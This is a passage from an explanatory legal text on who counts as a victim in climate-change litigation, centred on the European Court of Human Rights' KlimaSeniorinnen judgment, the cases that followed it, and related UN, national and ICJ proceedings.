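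Argentina called the children's complaint generic and said nothing connected its conduct to a fire in Tunisia or rising seas in the Pacific. The Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted the children as victims, as Egler (2025) notes in *Sacchi et al. v Argentina et al*. It also held that a state can be responsible for the effects of its emissions on children abroad. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Sacchi, et al. v. Argentina, et al*, the children had shown that the harm to their rights was reasonably foreseeable. They did not have to prove at this stage that Argentine emissions had caused a particular illness.

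The complaint still failed because the children had not first gone to the courts of the countries they accused. They had said that this would be futile, as the campaigner from Port Hope had said of Canadian courts four decades earlier. The requirement was harder for the children to meet, because they would have needed to bring cases in five countries, mostly as foreigners.

In *Daniel Billy and others v. Australia* (2022), eight Torres Strait Islanders from four low-lying islands off northern Australia complained to the UN Human Rights Committee on behalf of themselves and six of their children. They described flooded villages and burial grounds, gardens that salt water had ruined, and the decline of the sea animals they ate and used in their traditions. The Committee accepted them as victims because they already suffered these effects, depended closely on the islands and had few options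 for moving elsewhere.

The UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated the Torres Strait Islanders' rights to home, family life and culture by failing to protect their islands in time, notably through delays in building seawalls. It did not order Australia to cut its emissions, and a majority rejected the claim under the right to life. The islanders had said their homes could become uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years, and the majority thought this left Australia time to protect or, if necessary, relocate them.

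## KlimaSeniorinnen: the association wins and its members are turned away, 2016 to 2024

Summer heat in Switzerland makes a less obvious case for victim status than the flooding of the Torres Strait Islands. It mostly harms people who are already old or ill, in a rich country with good hospitals, and many of them can protect themselves by staying indoors. In 2016 a group of Swiss women of pensionable age founded Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (roughly "Senior Women for Climate Protection Switzerland") to take action over the heat. The association grew to more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73, and nearly 650 of them were 75 or older.

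Four members sued alongside the association, and the European Court of Human Rights decided their case, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, on 9 April 2024. The court had never before found that a state violated the Convention by doing too little to limit climate change.

### Why older women sued

Under Swiss law, a person can challenge what the federal authorities do or fail to do only if it affects her differently from the general population. Older women had good evidence of such a difference. They cited research showing that heat kills more people in Europe than any other climate hazard, and that women over 75 are more likely than other people to die early or suffer serious harm to their health because of it. Worldwide, heat-related deaths among people over 65 rose by about 68% between the early 2000s and 2017–2021, though probably partly because there were more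 old people. In *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, Wewerinke-Singh (2025), a legal scholar who intervened in the case, points to the extra deaths among elderly people in Switzerland during the heatwaves of 2003 and 2015.

The four women also had health problems of their own. Ruth Schaub, born in 1931, wore a pacemaker. She had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in August 2015 and had once gone to hospital after another collapse. She died before the judgment. Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon had heart and circulation problems. On the hottest days she stayed at home with the blinds down, measured her blood pressure and adjusted her medication, and she said that the thermometer ran her life from May to September. Bruna Molinari had asthma and a chronic lung disease, and her doctor thought it highly probable that heatwaves caused by climate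 change were making them worse. Marie Budry, the youngest, had asthma and said that the heat took away all her energy, but she had never seen a doctor about it.

In November 2016 they asked the Swiss government to cut domestic emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by 2020, and at least 50% by 2030. The official target for 2020 was 20%. In 2015 a court in The Hague had ordered the Netherlands to make the same 25% cut.

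### Three refusals in Switzerland

The environment ministry rejected the request in April 2017 because the women wanted general rules to reduce emissions worldwide, not only in their own surroundings. It told them to use their political rights.

The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their appeal in November 2018, reasoning that climate change would harm other people too. It listed heat in cities, dehydration in small children, diseases carried into new areas by ticks and mosquitoes, and damage to farming, forestry and winter tourism. The judges concluded that women over 75 were not close enough to the issue, compared with everyone else, and called the case an actio popularis. The list is weak support for that conclusion. It shows that climate change harms many groups in different ways, but harm to winter tourism does not make the danger to a woman with a pacemaker any more ordinary.

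Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Supreme Court, relied on timing instead. In May 2020 it cited an IPCC projection that the world would reach 1.5°C of warming around 2040, when Marie Budry, the youngest of the four women, will be 98. The court reasoned that there was still time to stay well below 2°C. It concluded that the government's omissions did not yet affect the women's rights with "sufficient intensity". This reasoning treats the temperature limit as the point at which harm begins, although the women were complaining about heatwaves that had already happened.

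Both courts considered only the four individuals and left open whether the association could sue.

### A special test for individuals

A Grand Chamber of seventeen judges heard the case. It first addressed the problem that the existing rules on victims would exclude nobody, since climate change affects everyone to some degree or puts them at real risk. Asking how near an applicant lives to the source does not help identify victims of carbon dioxide emissions, because the gas warms the climate in the same way wherever it comes from.

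The judges worried that if they let too many people complain, anyone could use the courts to change general climate policy, which would upset the separation of powers. They also worried that letting in too few could leave people whose rights suffered with no court to go to, even when a government had obviously neglected its duties. They added that the people climate change will hurt most are at a political disadvantage, because much of the burden will fall on later generations.

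They therefore set two conditions for an individual who complains that a state has failed to combat climate change:

1. She faces a high intensity of exposure to its adverse effects, so that the harm or the risk of harm to her is significant.
2. She has a pressing need for individual protection, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

The Court described this threshold as especially high. Judges consider how likely, distant, severe and long-lasting the effects are, whether the risk is local or general, and what makes the applicant vulnerable. A serious enough risk of future harm can meet the test, but only in exceptional cases.

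Two people who are equally ill can fare differently under the second condition. Suppose two women have the same lung disease and live through the same heatwave. One has a cool flat and daily visits from a nurse. The other lives in a town with no cooled public building, on a pension too small for air conditioning. The second woman is much more likely to count as a victim, although the state's emissions policy is the same for both.

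The four Swiss women failed this test. The judges accepted that they belonged to a particularly vulnerable group and that heatwaves had affected their quality of life, but held that each woman had to show her own need for protection. They found that none of the women had a critical medical condition that she could not relieve through the adaptation measures available in Switzerland or through reasonable precautions of her own. The government had shown that information campaigns and other practical steps had brought heat deaths well below their pre-2015 level.

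In effect, some of what the women described as harm counted against them. Volkoff Peschon's days behind closed blinds were evidence that heat restricted her life, but also that she could cope with it. The condition also mixes a state's duty to protect people from heat with its duty to cut emissions. A state can protect old people from heat and still emit far too much, and the better it protects them, the less able they are to complain about its emissions. The condition would suit a claim for a cooling centre or a home visit much better, because these can be provided to the person who needs them. The women were asking for national emission cuts, which cannot protect one resident more than another.

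### An association without a victim among its members

For climate cases, the Strasbourg Court created a more general rule on associations than the one it had used in the Câmpeanu case, drawing on the Aarhus Convention, a European treaty that gives environmental organisations access to courts. To have representative standing, an association must meet three conditions:

1. It is lawfully established in the country concerned, or has standing to act there.
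2. Its statutes commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other people in the country, which may include protecting them from climate change.
3. It is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people whose lives, health or well-being climate change threatens.

On the third condition, the judges consider the association's membership, activities and governance, whether it works for profit, and whether letting it sue would serve the proper administration of justice. The association does not have to show that any of its members would qualify as a victim.

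The Grand Chamber let associations sue mainly because climate damage may be irreversible. It reasoned that a state must act in time to protect people who are already suffering and people whose rights may otherwise be severely and permanently damaged later, and that associations should be able to sue on behalf of both groups. Waiting for individuals who met the strict test could mean waiting until the damage was done. The judges also thought that a collective body may be one of the few ways for people with little political influence to be heard.

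The Court held that states owe their duties under the Convention to people alive now, not to the unborn, although it recognised that later generations would bear a growing burden and had no part in today's decisions. An association can therefore sue over harm that will occur in 2060, but only on behalf of people who already exist. KlimaSeniorinnen was an unusual body to benefit from an argument about the future, since its members' average age was 73 and few of them will live to see the second half of the century. However, its statutes committed it to acting for the general public and future generations as well as for its members.

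The association met all three conditions. Wewerinke-Singh notes that the judges did not explain in what sense it was representative, which leaves later associations unsure what they must prove. Its 2,000 members from the group most endangered by heat must have helped. It is less clear how an organisation would show that it represents a country's children, who may not be able to join without their parents' consent.

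The Dutch legislature had written a rule with much the same effect, which let Urgenda bundle residents' interests. The Strasbourg judges had to derive their rule from Article 34, which allows applications from an organisation that claims to be a victim itself.

### What Switzerland had failed to do

The judges held, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8. They interpreted the article to include a right to effective state protection from the serious adverse effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life. They saw no need to decide separately on the right to life under Article 2.

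The Strasbourg Court leaves governments some room for choice, called the margin of appreciation. In KlimaSeniorinnen, it left states little room on whether to combat climate change and what goals to set, because scientists agree on the danger and governments have already committed themselves to avoiding it. It left them wide discretion over the means. A government may tax petrol or subsidise trains, for example, as long as its total emissions fall.

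States must adopt and apply rules capable of limiting climate change, and should in principle reach net-zero emissions within about three decades. Paragraph 550 of the judgment sets out what the Court checks. Governments have to give due regard to the need to:

- set a date for carbon neutrality and work out the remaining carbon budget up to that date, or quantify future emissions in an equivalent way;
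- set intermediate targets and pathways, by sector or by some other method, that can meet the overall goal;
- provide evidence of whether they are meeting those targets;
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- act in good time and consistently when they write and carry out the rules.

A failure on one point does not automatically put a state in breach, because the Court judges the policy as a whole. States must also help people adapt to the most severe or imminent effects, publish information and let the public take part in decisions.

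Switzerland had missed its 2020 emissions target, its law did not cover the years after 2024, and it had never quantified how much it could still emit. The government argued that there was no agreed method for calculating a national carbon budget. The Court did not accept this as a reason for having no figure, and doubted that a regulatory framework could work without one.

Switzerland's emissions were small, at about 43 million tonnes in 2020, and the country had produced 0.18% of humanity's carbon dioxide emissions up to then. As in *Urgenda*, this was no defence. The association had to show only that the measures the government had failed to take had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that the heatwaves would have been milder if Switzerland had acted properly.

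The Strasbourg Court was also more cautious than the Dutch courts about the remedy. It left Switzerland to choose its own measures under the supervision of other European governments, and did not order the 25% or 50% cuts the women had asked for or set any other figure.

All seventeen judges agreed that Switzerland had violated the association's right to a court hearing under Article 6. The Swiss courts had not taken the scientific evidence seriously or examined whether the association could sue. The ruling clearly departs from the two Swiss nuclear cases, which the neighbours lost under the same article for lack of an imminent danger. The judges held that where harm is real and highly probable unless the state acts, courts should not turn a claimant away only because the harm is not strictly imminent, since they would then be unable to hear claims about many of the gravest climate risks.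 The neighbours of Beznau II might still lose under this reasoning, because a reactor accident is possible at any time but not highly probable.

### Two other cases on the same day

The Grand Chamber dismissed two other climate cases on 9 April 2024. Damien Carême, a former mayor of Grande-Synthe, a low-lying town on the Channel coast, brought one of them, *Carême v. France*. He complained that France was doing too little about the climate and that flooding threatened his home. The Court held that he was not a victim of risks to the town because he had since moved away. He also argued that his asthma made him vulnerable, but the judges refused to consider this because he had not mentioned it in his original application.

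Carême's own case therefore gives little guidance on how ill an applicant has to be. It does show that an applicant can lose a personal connection with a threatened place by moving away, even though the threat remains. The town itself had already won a case against the French government in France's highest administrative court, which accepted its standing because of its exposed position on the coast.

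In the more ambitious *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, six young people from Portugal sued their own country and 32 other European states over wildfires, heat and the prospect of worse. The Convention obliges each state to protect people within its jurisdiction, which normally means its territory. The applicants argued that the other states, through their emissions, controlled what happened to the six. The Court replied that accepting this argument would give every member state duties towards people almost anywhere in the world, and would turn the Convention into a global climate treaty.

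The complaint against Portugal failed because the applicants had gone to Strasbourg without first suing in Portuguese courts. The Portuguese constitution contains a right to a healthy environment that people can enforce in those courts, and the Strasbourg judges saw no special reason to excuse the applicants from trying. The judges did not decide whether any of the six applicants was a victim.

The Strasbourg Court takes a narrower view of jurisdiction than the UN's children's rights committee did in *Sacchi*. As a result, an association can sue Switzerland on behalf of people in Geneva, but not people in Lisbon harmed by the same emissions. Wewerinke-Singh reports that scholars disagree about how much this matters. Some see a gap in protection for people harmed by another country's emissions. Others think the gap is small, because every state in the Convention system now has the same duty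 to cut its emissions, and people can enforce it at home. The second view assumes that someone in each country will manage to sue.

### A public-interest suit in disguise?

Judge Tim Eicke, a British lawyer, was the only dissenter. He agreed that the Swiss courts should have given the association a proper hearing but thought the majority had legislated on everything else. He saw nothing in the Convention's text to support a state duty to limit climate change, and thought the majority had in effect created a new right to a healthy environment. He also thought the special rule for associations risked bringing in the actio popularis that Article 34 excludes. He feared that the judgment would distract governments by tying up their climate measures in litigation, and raise false hopes that courts could provide the answer.

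Eicke objected partly on democratic grounds. Swiss voters had narrowly rejected a stricter emissions law in a June 2021 referendum, and in the Beznau II case the Court had treated a similar vote on nuclear power as a reason to leave the matter to politics. The majority in 2024 accepted that judges cannot replace parliaments, but held that a majority of voters cannot override the rule of law. That answer is sound if the Convention contains the duty the majority found in it, but Eicke's main point was that it does not.

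Some academic critics of the standing rules ask how an association can sue for people who have not suffered enough to sue for themselves. Others think the Court's test for individuals is too strict. Wewerinke-Singh criticises the Court for mentioning older women's vulnerability mostly in passing, without considering whether the combination of age and sex justified a more flexible test. The Court has since turned away individuals in cases against several other countries.

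Judge Darian Pavli, who had voted with the majority, replied to the critics in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). He did not deny that climate change harms many people in Europe, perhaps most. He explained that individual complaints are for those who face more than average or "manageable" hardship, and that an association can bring everyone else's claims. He acknowledged that judicial policy partly influenced the rule, and thought this proper as long as people had another way to obtain a remedy. He compared the association's role to class actions over competition, consumer rights and data protection, where many people who have each suffered a little can challenge the combined effect.

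The comparison with a class action is helpful but inexact. If a phone company overcharges a million customers by two euros each, every customer could in principle sue for her two euros, and a class action merely makes suing worthwhile. The Strasbourg rule goes further than bundling individual claims, because it did not require any member of KlimaSeniorinnen to be able to bring a claim of her own.

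Pavli's defence is stronger if the test for individuals is read as a way of limiting the number of applications. On that reading, the four women had suffered some harm but did not need a separate case, because their association could bring the same complaint. The association was then defending the rights of real people, unlike someone who merely objects to government policy. This reading fits less well with Article 34, which contains no limit on numbers and requires an applicant to claim to be a victim. Eicke's argument is stronger on the text. But following him would have left no one in Switzerland able to complain to Strasbourg, unless the Court also relaxed the test for individuals and accepted a very large number of applications.

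In his Verfassungsblog article, Pavli also suggested that an individual's best chance of success would be to show both serious exposure and a lack of workable protection. The authorities might have provided no protection, or protection that was inadequate or intolerably burdensome for someone in her position. He urged national courts to admit the same associations that Strasbourg does. Otherwise, the Strasbourg judges would have to establish complicated facts about a country's science and policy without an earlier judgment to work from.

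### Switzerland's response

Reactions in Switzerland ranged from celebration to calls to leave the Convention, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*. In June 2024 both chambers of parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. About six months after the judgment, the government asked for the case to be closed because it considered itself fully compliant, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. The association, several groups of NGOs and the national human rights institution all objected. EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space take 2* explains that they wanted a plan of specific further measures instead of a report on what Switzerland had already done.

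The decision lies with the Committee of Ministers, through which the Council of Europe's member governments supervise how states carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In March 2025 the Committee noted that Switzerland had filled some gaps. A revised law with goals and measures up to 2030 had taken effect that January, but the Committee still wanted proof that the framework was based on a carbon budget or some other limit on national emissions.

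The Committee was much more satisfied at its second review of the European Court of Human Rights judgment, in September 2025. It strongly welcomed the new framework and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". But it kept the case open and invited the government to consider an independent body to monitor its climate policy. Greenpeace Schweiz objected in *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgement insufficient* that Switzerland still had no credible carbon budget for 1.5°C. Three legal scholars also criticised the Committee for concluding that Switzerland had in effect complied on this point, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *More fallout from the Strasbourg Court’s climate change judgment* (2025).

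The disagreement is about what the figure has to show. Suppose a country emits 40 million tonnes a year and plans to reduce this evenly to zero over 25 years. Its future emissions will be

40 × 25 ÷ 2 = 500 million tonnes.

That calculation adds up the planned emissions, but it cannot show whether 500 million tonnes is too much. To find out, the government would have to start from how much the world can still emit and decide what its own fair share is. Paragraph 550 permits an equivalent to a carbon budget, so the Committee's reading is possible. But the paragraph also requires the result to fit the country's wider climate commitments, and adding up planned emissions does not test whether it does.

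On 30 September 2026 the Swiss government told the Committee that it would not create an independent climate council. It preferred to strengthen its existing arrangements and had commissioned an outside expert report on them, which the Committee welcomed. In *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, Boillet and Blattner (2026) call the refusal part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment.

In its third decision, published on 4 December 2026, the Committee warned that Switzerland might miss its 2030 target under current plans and asked how the government intended to meet it (Südostschweiz, *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*). It also asked for concrete steps towards effective monitoring. In *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026), Greenpeace Schweiz and the association jointly said that Switzerland's refusal to carry out the full judgment was unacceptable after a summer in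 which heat had killed more than 50,000 people in European cities.

The record so far gives Eicke's doubts about litigation some support. The new law filled the gap after 2024, but Switzerland would have needed rules for those years anyway. The Committee has got the government to explain itself three times, which the government might not otherwise have done. But the Committee's members are themselves governments with climate duties, and they may hesitate to set a demanding standard for another member. The Committee will examine the case again by December 2027, according to La Télé's *La Suisse sommée de clarifier ses intentions climatiques* (2026).

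## Applying the victim test, 2024 to 2026

The judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* called their threshold for individuals especially high, and by the end of July 2026 nobody had met it. The Strasbourg Court ruled on five more climate cases in 2025 and held that none of the twenty individuals who took part in them was a victim.

Two young Italian women each sued Italy and more than thirty other countries in the European Court of Human Rights, in *Daniela Uricchio against Italy and 31 Others* (2025) and *Elena De Conto against Italy and 32 Others* (2025). The court dismissed the claims against the other countries for the same reason as in *Duarte Agostinho* and considered only those against Italy. Nine young Germans brought the third case, *Engels and Others v. Germany* (2025), against the climate law that parliament had amended after *Neubauer*. The fourth case, *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*,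 concerned oil exploration. In the fifth, *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, the applicants wanted a ban on selling fossil fuels.

| Case | Harm the individuals claimed | Evidence | Why they failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uricchio* | Allergies, rashes and breathing problems in hot weather; anxiety and nightmares after a flood | Three extracts from a weather website and a press article | No medical documents |
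| *De Conto* | Severe anxiety about storms, floods and a hotter future | Press articles and four medical reports | No report mentioned severe anxiety or a link to climate change |
| *Engels* | Health risks from heat, ozone and air pollution; bacteria in Lake Constance; floods in Hamburg | Descriptions of conditions where they lived | Claims too general; no critical illness that adaptation could not relieve |
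| *Greenpeace Nordic* | Climate anxiety and grief; threats to Sámi fishing and reindeer herding | Expert reports on Norway and the Arctic | No medical certificates; hardship not shown to be of "high intensity" |
| *Fliegenschnee* | Risks from being young, from a heart condition and from drought on a farm | Nothing that documented the effects on them | No proof that climate change had affected them personally |

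### What the medical evidence had to show

De Conto submitted medical reports describing an impulse control disorder, an eating disorder and symptoms of two behavioural disorders, but they dated from 2016 and 2017, before the October 2018 storm that she said had made her anxious. Uricchio's documents showed that southern Italy had been hot and that a flash flood had hit the city of Matera, but contained nothing about her.

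These two refusals are easy to defend, since the judges could not tell whether either woman had the condition she complained of. Stronger medical evidence might still not have been enough. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, Bruna Molinari's claim also failed, even though she had a doctor's opinion that climate change was very probably worsening her illness.

The Norwegian applicants had a stronger case. Mia Chamberlain said she had suffered several episodes of depression and climate anxiety and had sometimes missed school. The European Court of Human Rights did not dismiss such conditions as trivial, but it wanted certificates confirming each diagnosis and its severity. It also looked for effects worse than "any young person living in Norway" who knew about climate change might experience. That comparison comes close to requiring an injury distinct from other people's, a requirement the German constitutional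 court had declined to impose in *Neubauer*.

Three of the six Norwegian applicants identified as Sámi. Ella Marie Hætta Isaksen said the Tana River, which had always fed her community, was now closed to salmon fishing. Lasse Eriksen Bjørn described a winter when rain froze on the snow and reindeer could not reach the lichen beneath. Nobody questioned the expert data on these changes. The Court accepted that climate change threatened the Sámi way of life, but could not conclude that the hardship to the three was of high intensity. All six applicants lived in Oslo, though the Court did not give this as a reason. By contrast, the Torres Strait Islanders, whom the UN Human Rights Committee accepted as victims, still lived on the islands that were flooding and ate what they caught there.

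Kınık objects in *The ECtHR's Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases* that members of a vulnerable group now have to show that they are even more vulnerable than the rest of the group. Individuals will rarely find such proof, because scientists mostly study the effects of climate change on populations. This is a serious difficulty for a claim about culture, since a closed river affects every family that fished in it, but less so for a claim about an illness that a doctor can observe getting worse on hot days.

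The German applicants also made the argument about future freedom that had won in *Neubauer*. The European Court of Human Rights recorded the argument but did not answer it separately, and held that none of the nine was a victim. Several of them have since returned to the German constitutional court, this time alongside an environmental association that relies on *KlimaSeniorinnen* for its standing.

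### The dispute over personal adaptation

In *Engels*, the judges observed that none of the applicants had a critical medical condition that Germany's adaptation measures, or "reasonable measures of personal adaptation", could not relieve. They used nearly the same words about the Norwegian applicants. In neither case did they explain what a teenager in Munich or Oslo could reasonably be expected to do, or who should pay for it.

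Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) cites Rundel's criticism that this approach risks shifting the burden from the state to the individual. Völkerrechtsblog's *Adaptation and Victim Status in ECtHR Climate Litigation* (2026) similarly compares personal adaptation to a remedy that people must exhaust before they can hold the state responsible.

The requirement is sensible when the harm is easily relieved. If longer pollen seasons make a man's hay fever worse and a cheap tablet stops it, he has little need of an international court. The requirement is harder to apply to someone like Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon, who coped with the hottest days by staying at home. The Court's wording refers only to the medical condition, so it is unclear how far such a loss of private life counts. Judge Pavli has written, in an article rather than a ruling, that an intolerably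 burdensome form of protection should not count against an applicant.

A pending British case avoids part of the problem by challenging the government's adaptation policy. Friends of the Earth, an environmental organisation, brought it with two men in July 2025, after losing in the English courts. Doug Paulley has several disabilities that heat makes worse, and the shared rooms of his care home get very hot. Kevin Jordan's seaside home was demolished because storms and rising seas had put it in danger of being washed away. According to Völkerrechtsblog, both could qualify as victims, because Jordan could not have saved his house by taking adaptation measures himself and a better programme for care homes would help Paulley directly.

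The Court has required much less of applicants in cases about local pollution. According to Völkerrechtsblog, when severe damage affects a whole region, people count as victims because they live there, without having to prove specific effects on their health. The Court can accept this because local pollution, unlike climate change, is confined to a limited area.

### What Greenpeace Nordic won without winning

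In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth Norway challenged the decision and lost in the Norwegian Supreme Court in December 2020. By the time the Strasbourg Court ruled, on 28 October 2025, companies had given up all ten licences.

The European Court of Human Rights heard the complaint anyway. People have a right to information about a planned activity so that they can assess and avoid the danger, and the court held that this right does not depend on whether the danger later materialises. It also noted that one of the abandoned areas had already been licensed again.

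The government disputed that a licence to explore was closely enough linked to harm from climate change. The judges answered that companies in Norway cannot extract oil without exploring first, and that the need for further permits does not break the causal link. American judges reasoned differently in *Lighthiser*, where they rejected causation partly because it was uncertain what agencies would decide next.

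Both organisations had standing to sue on behalf of other people. Young Friends of the Earth had 5,224 members aged between 13 and 25, which is one way to show that it represents young people. Greenpeace Nordic is not a membership organisation, but it had 17,493 supporters in Norway at the end of 2023, and the Court accepted that it acted for them and for other people affected by climate change.

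The judges then set out what a state must do before it approves a project that could endanger people through climate change. It has to carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental assessment, in good faith and using the best available science. For oil and gas production this means at least the following:

1. The assessment must estimate the project's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home or abroad.
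2. The authorities must check whether the project is compatible with their national and international duties on climate change.
3. The public must have an informed say while all options are still open.

Including fuel burned abroad greatly increases an exporter's assessed emissions. Suppose pumping the oil from a Norwegian field releases 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and burning it releases 30 million, nearly all in other countries. An assessment limited to Norwegian territory would leave out more than nine tenths of the emissions.

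Norway had not done such an assessment before granting the licences, and the Court agreed that the process had not been fully comprehensive. It still unanimously found no violation, because the assessment could be done later. A company that finds oil needs approval for a development plan before extracting any, and an exploration licence does not entitle it to that approval. The judges relied on three safeguards at this stage. The Norwegian Supreme Court had said that the authorities must refuse a plan if climate concerns require it. The EFTA Court, which interprets European single-market rules for Norway, had held that national courts must undo the unlawful consequences of a missing assessment. The government had also promised to assess emissions from burning the fuel whenever it considered a new plan.

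This was generous to Norway, since the Court noted that the ministry had apparently approved several projects without any assessment of these emissions. The Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign, which intervened in the case, told the judges that the practice had continued despite the government's promise. It also argued that the last stage is too late to change course. If so, relying on that stage is hard to reconcile with the Court's requirement that people be consulted while all options are open.

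The duty is procedural, so a government that assesses a field's full emissions may still approve the field. Columbia Law School observes that the Court thereby avoided deciding whether states must limit fossil fuel production. Even so, the organisations obtained a rule that opponents of later projects can use in national courts before extraction begins.

### Why the Austrian association did worse

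The Austrian environmental organisation Global 2000 and three individuals asked a minister to ban sales of various fossil fuels from dates between 2025 and 2040. She refused, and the Austrian courts held that she had no power to impose such a ban. The Strasbourg Court declared the complaint inadmissible in a decision published on 11 December 2025.

Global 2000 was a recognised environmental organisation under Austrian law, but according to Climate Case Chart it had not submitted substantive documents about its statutes or members. The judges doubted it had shown that it defended human rights or represented people in Austria affected by climate change. They left the question open because the case failed on other grounds.

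ECHR Blog's *Learning from Inadmissibility* (2025) contrasts this with the acceptance of Greenpeace Nordic, and points out that the Austrians could hardly have been expected to document that they met a test that did not yet exist. They applied in November 2023, five months before *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The Norwegian application was older still, but the Court had asked Norway's government to respond, so both sides could add to their evidence. Greenpeace Nordic's supporter figures extend to two and a half years after it applied. The Court never asked Austria for a response, so Global 2000 had to rely on its original application form. Peters (2026), in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, draws the further lesson that official recognition as an environmental organisation is not enough for standing in Strasbourg.

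The case would probably have failed even with better documentation, because the applicants wanted one particular measure and the Court held that Article 8 does not entitle anyone to choose how a state cuts its emissions. The applicants could have argued that Austria's whole framework was inadequate. The government had admitted that its existing policies would miss the 2030 target, but the judges did not think this admission alone substantiated the claim.

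One of the individuals was a farmer who said that drought threatened her property. The Court had never applied the right to property to climate change and saw no basis in its case law for doing so. It added that she would not have qualified as a victim in any event. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) argues that the strict test should not apply to people whose property has already been damaged. On that view, a farmer who could document a ruined harvest would have a better chance than one who feared a future loss.

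### Müllner v. Austria

The strongest individual claimant so far is Müllner, an Austrian with multiple sclerosis. He also has Uhthoff's syndrome, which means that heat worsens his symptoms. Above 25°C he can no longer move independently and needs an electric wheelchair, according to Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026).

His illness supplies most of what was missing in the other cases. He has a diagnosis, a known mechanism and a temperature at which the effect begins, so he can show that heat harms him without comparing himself with other Austrians. Scientists can also estimate how climate change affects him. If it raised the number of days above 25°C from 60 a year to 80, for example, he would spend about twenty more days a year in the wheelchair, though nobody could say which twenty were due to climate change.

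Personal adaptation is the most likely obstacle. Air conditioning might keep his symptoms down at home, but it would not let him go out on hot days. A ruling would therefore have to address whether people have adapted successfully if they can stay well only by staying indoors, which the other cases left unclear.

Even if the Court accepts Müllner as a victim, he may lose on Austria's duties. The government argues that it follows EU climate law and that the Court should presume this is enough. The presumption, from *Bosphorus v. Ireland*, covers states that carry out binding obligations under an organisation that protects rights as well as the Convention does. Müllner replies that EU law sets only minimum targets, which leaves Austria free to do more. This is a good answer because the presumption applies only where a state has no discretion. He adds that, based on an equal share per person,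 the EU's own scientific advisers put the EU's remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C at no more than 27 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, and that EU targets allow considerably more.

He applied in March 2021, and the Court gave the case priority. But it was still pending on 28 July 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog, sixteen months after his last submission.

### The residents of Bonaire

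National courts have also followed the Strasbourg judgment. Greenpeace and several residents of Bonaire sued the Netherlands for failing to protect the Caribbean island adequately from climate change. In September 2024 the District Court in The Hague let Greenpeace proceed on behalf of the island's population. It did not let the individual residents proceed because they had not shown a sufficient interest of their own alongside the organisation's claim.

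In January 2026 the same court ruled for Greenpeace. It found that the state had violated the islanders' rights under the Convention, partly by treating them worse than people in the European Netherlands, for whom it had planned adaptation earlier and more systematically. It ordered the government to put binding emission targets into law and to draw up an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire.

Like the Swiss women, the residents could not remain claimants but got much of what they wanted from the case. The discrimination claim also made the judges' task easier, because it let them compare what the same government had done for two groups of its own citizens. Judging Bonaire's protection only in absolute terms would have required a standard for how much is enough.

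### A house in Peru and a 1% risk

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, could easily show who he was and what he stood to lose. He owned a house in the city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake that had grown as the ice melted. If ice or rock fell into the lake, a wave could flood the city, as had happened in 1941. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE in Germany, basing his claim on property law rather than human rights. He wanted the company to pay roughly €17,000, about 0.5% of the cost of protecting the city from the lake, in line with its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions.

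The Higher Regional Court in Hamm sent judges and experts to Huaraz, Peru, to examine Saúl Luciano Lliuya's claim against the energy company RWE. On 28 May 2025 it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable under German civil law for damage on another continent. But it dismissed his claim because the expert evidence put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%, which the judges considered too low to count as a threat to his property under that law.

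If the risk is the same every year, the annual probability *p* follows from

1 − (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.01, so *p* ≈ 0.00034, or about 1 in 3,000.

The risk to Luciano Lliuya's house was small, but far larger than some risks that courts have accepted. In the American case about the ozone layer, each group member's risk was two thousand times smaller than his, but the group was large enough that a few members were expected to develop cancer.

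His neighbours could not have helped him in the same way, because adding them as claimants would have increased the damage at stake but not the probability of the flood. If a thousand homeowners each face an independent 1% risk, about ten of them will probably suffer a loss, but if they all face the same flood, and it has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 99% chance that none of them will lose anything.

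## The 2025 advisory opinions: duties stated without a claimant

Law students in the Pacific got around the rules on who may sue by persuading governments to seek an advisory opinion, which a court gives in answer to a legal question from an authorised body. The procedure has no claimant or defendant, and the court does not order anyone to do anything.

The campaign for an advisory opinion began with students at the University of the South Pacific, according to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld. They wanted to know what states must do about climate change, and chose the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations. They could not have sued there themselves, because only states can be parties to its cases. Vanuatu and other small island states began seeking an opinion in September 2021, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International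 Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. On 29 March 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted the request, which had 132 co-sponsors, without a vote.

The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) reproduces the General Assembly's two questions. The first was what duties states have to protect the climate system "for States and for present and future generations". The second was what legal consequences follow when a state has caused significant harm, for other states and for "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations".

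### Why nobody had to be a victim

The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to request an opinion from the International Court of Justice on "any legal question". The court may decline only for compelling reasons, and the judges unanimously found none. One participant worried that the judges would be making law, but they replied that the court states the law as it exists.

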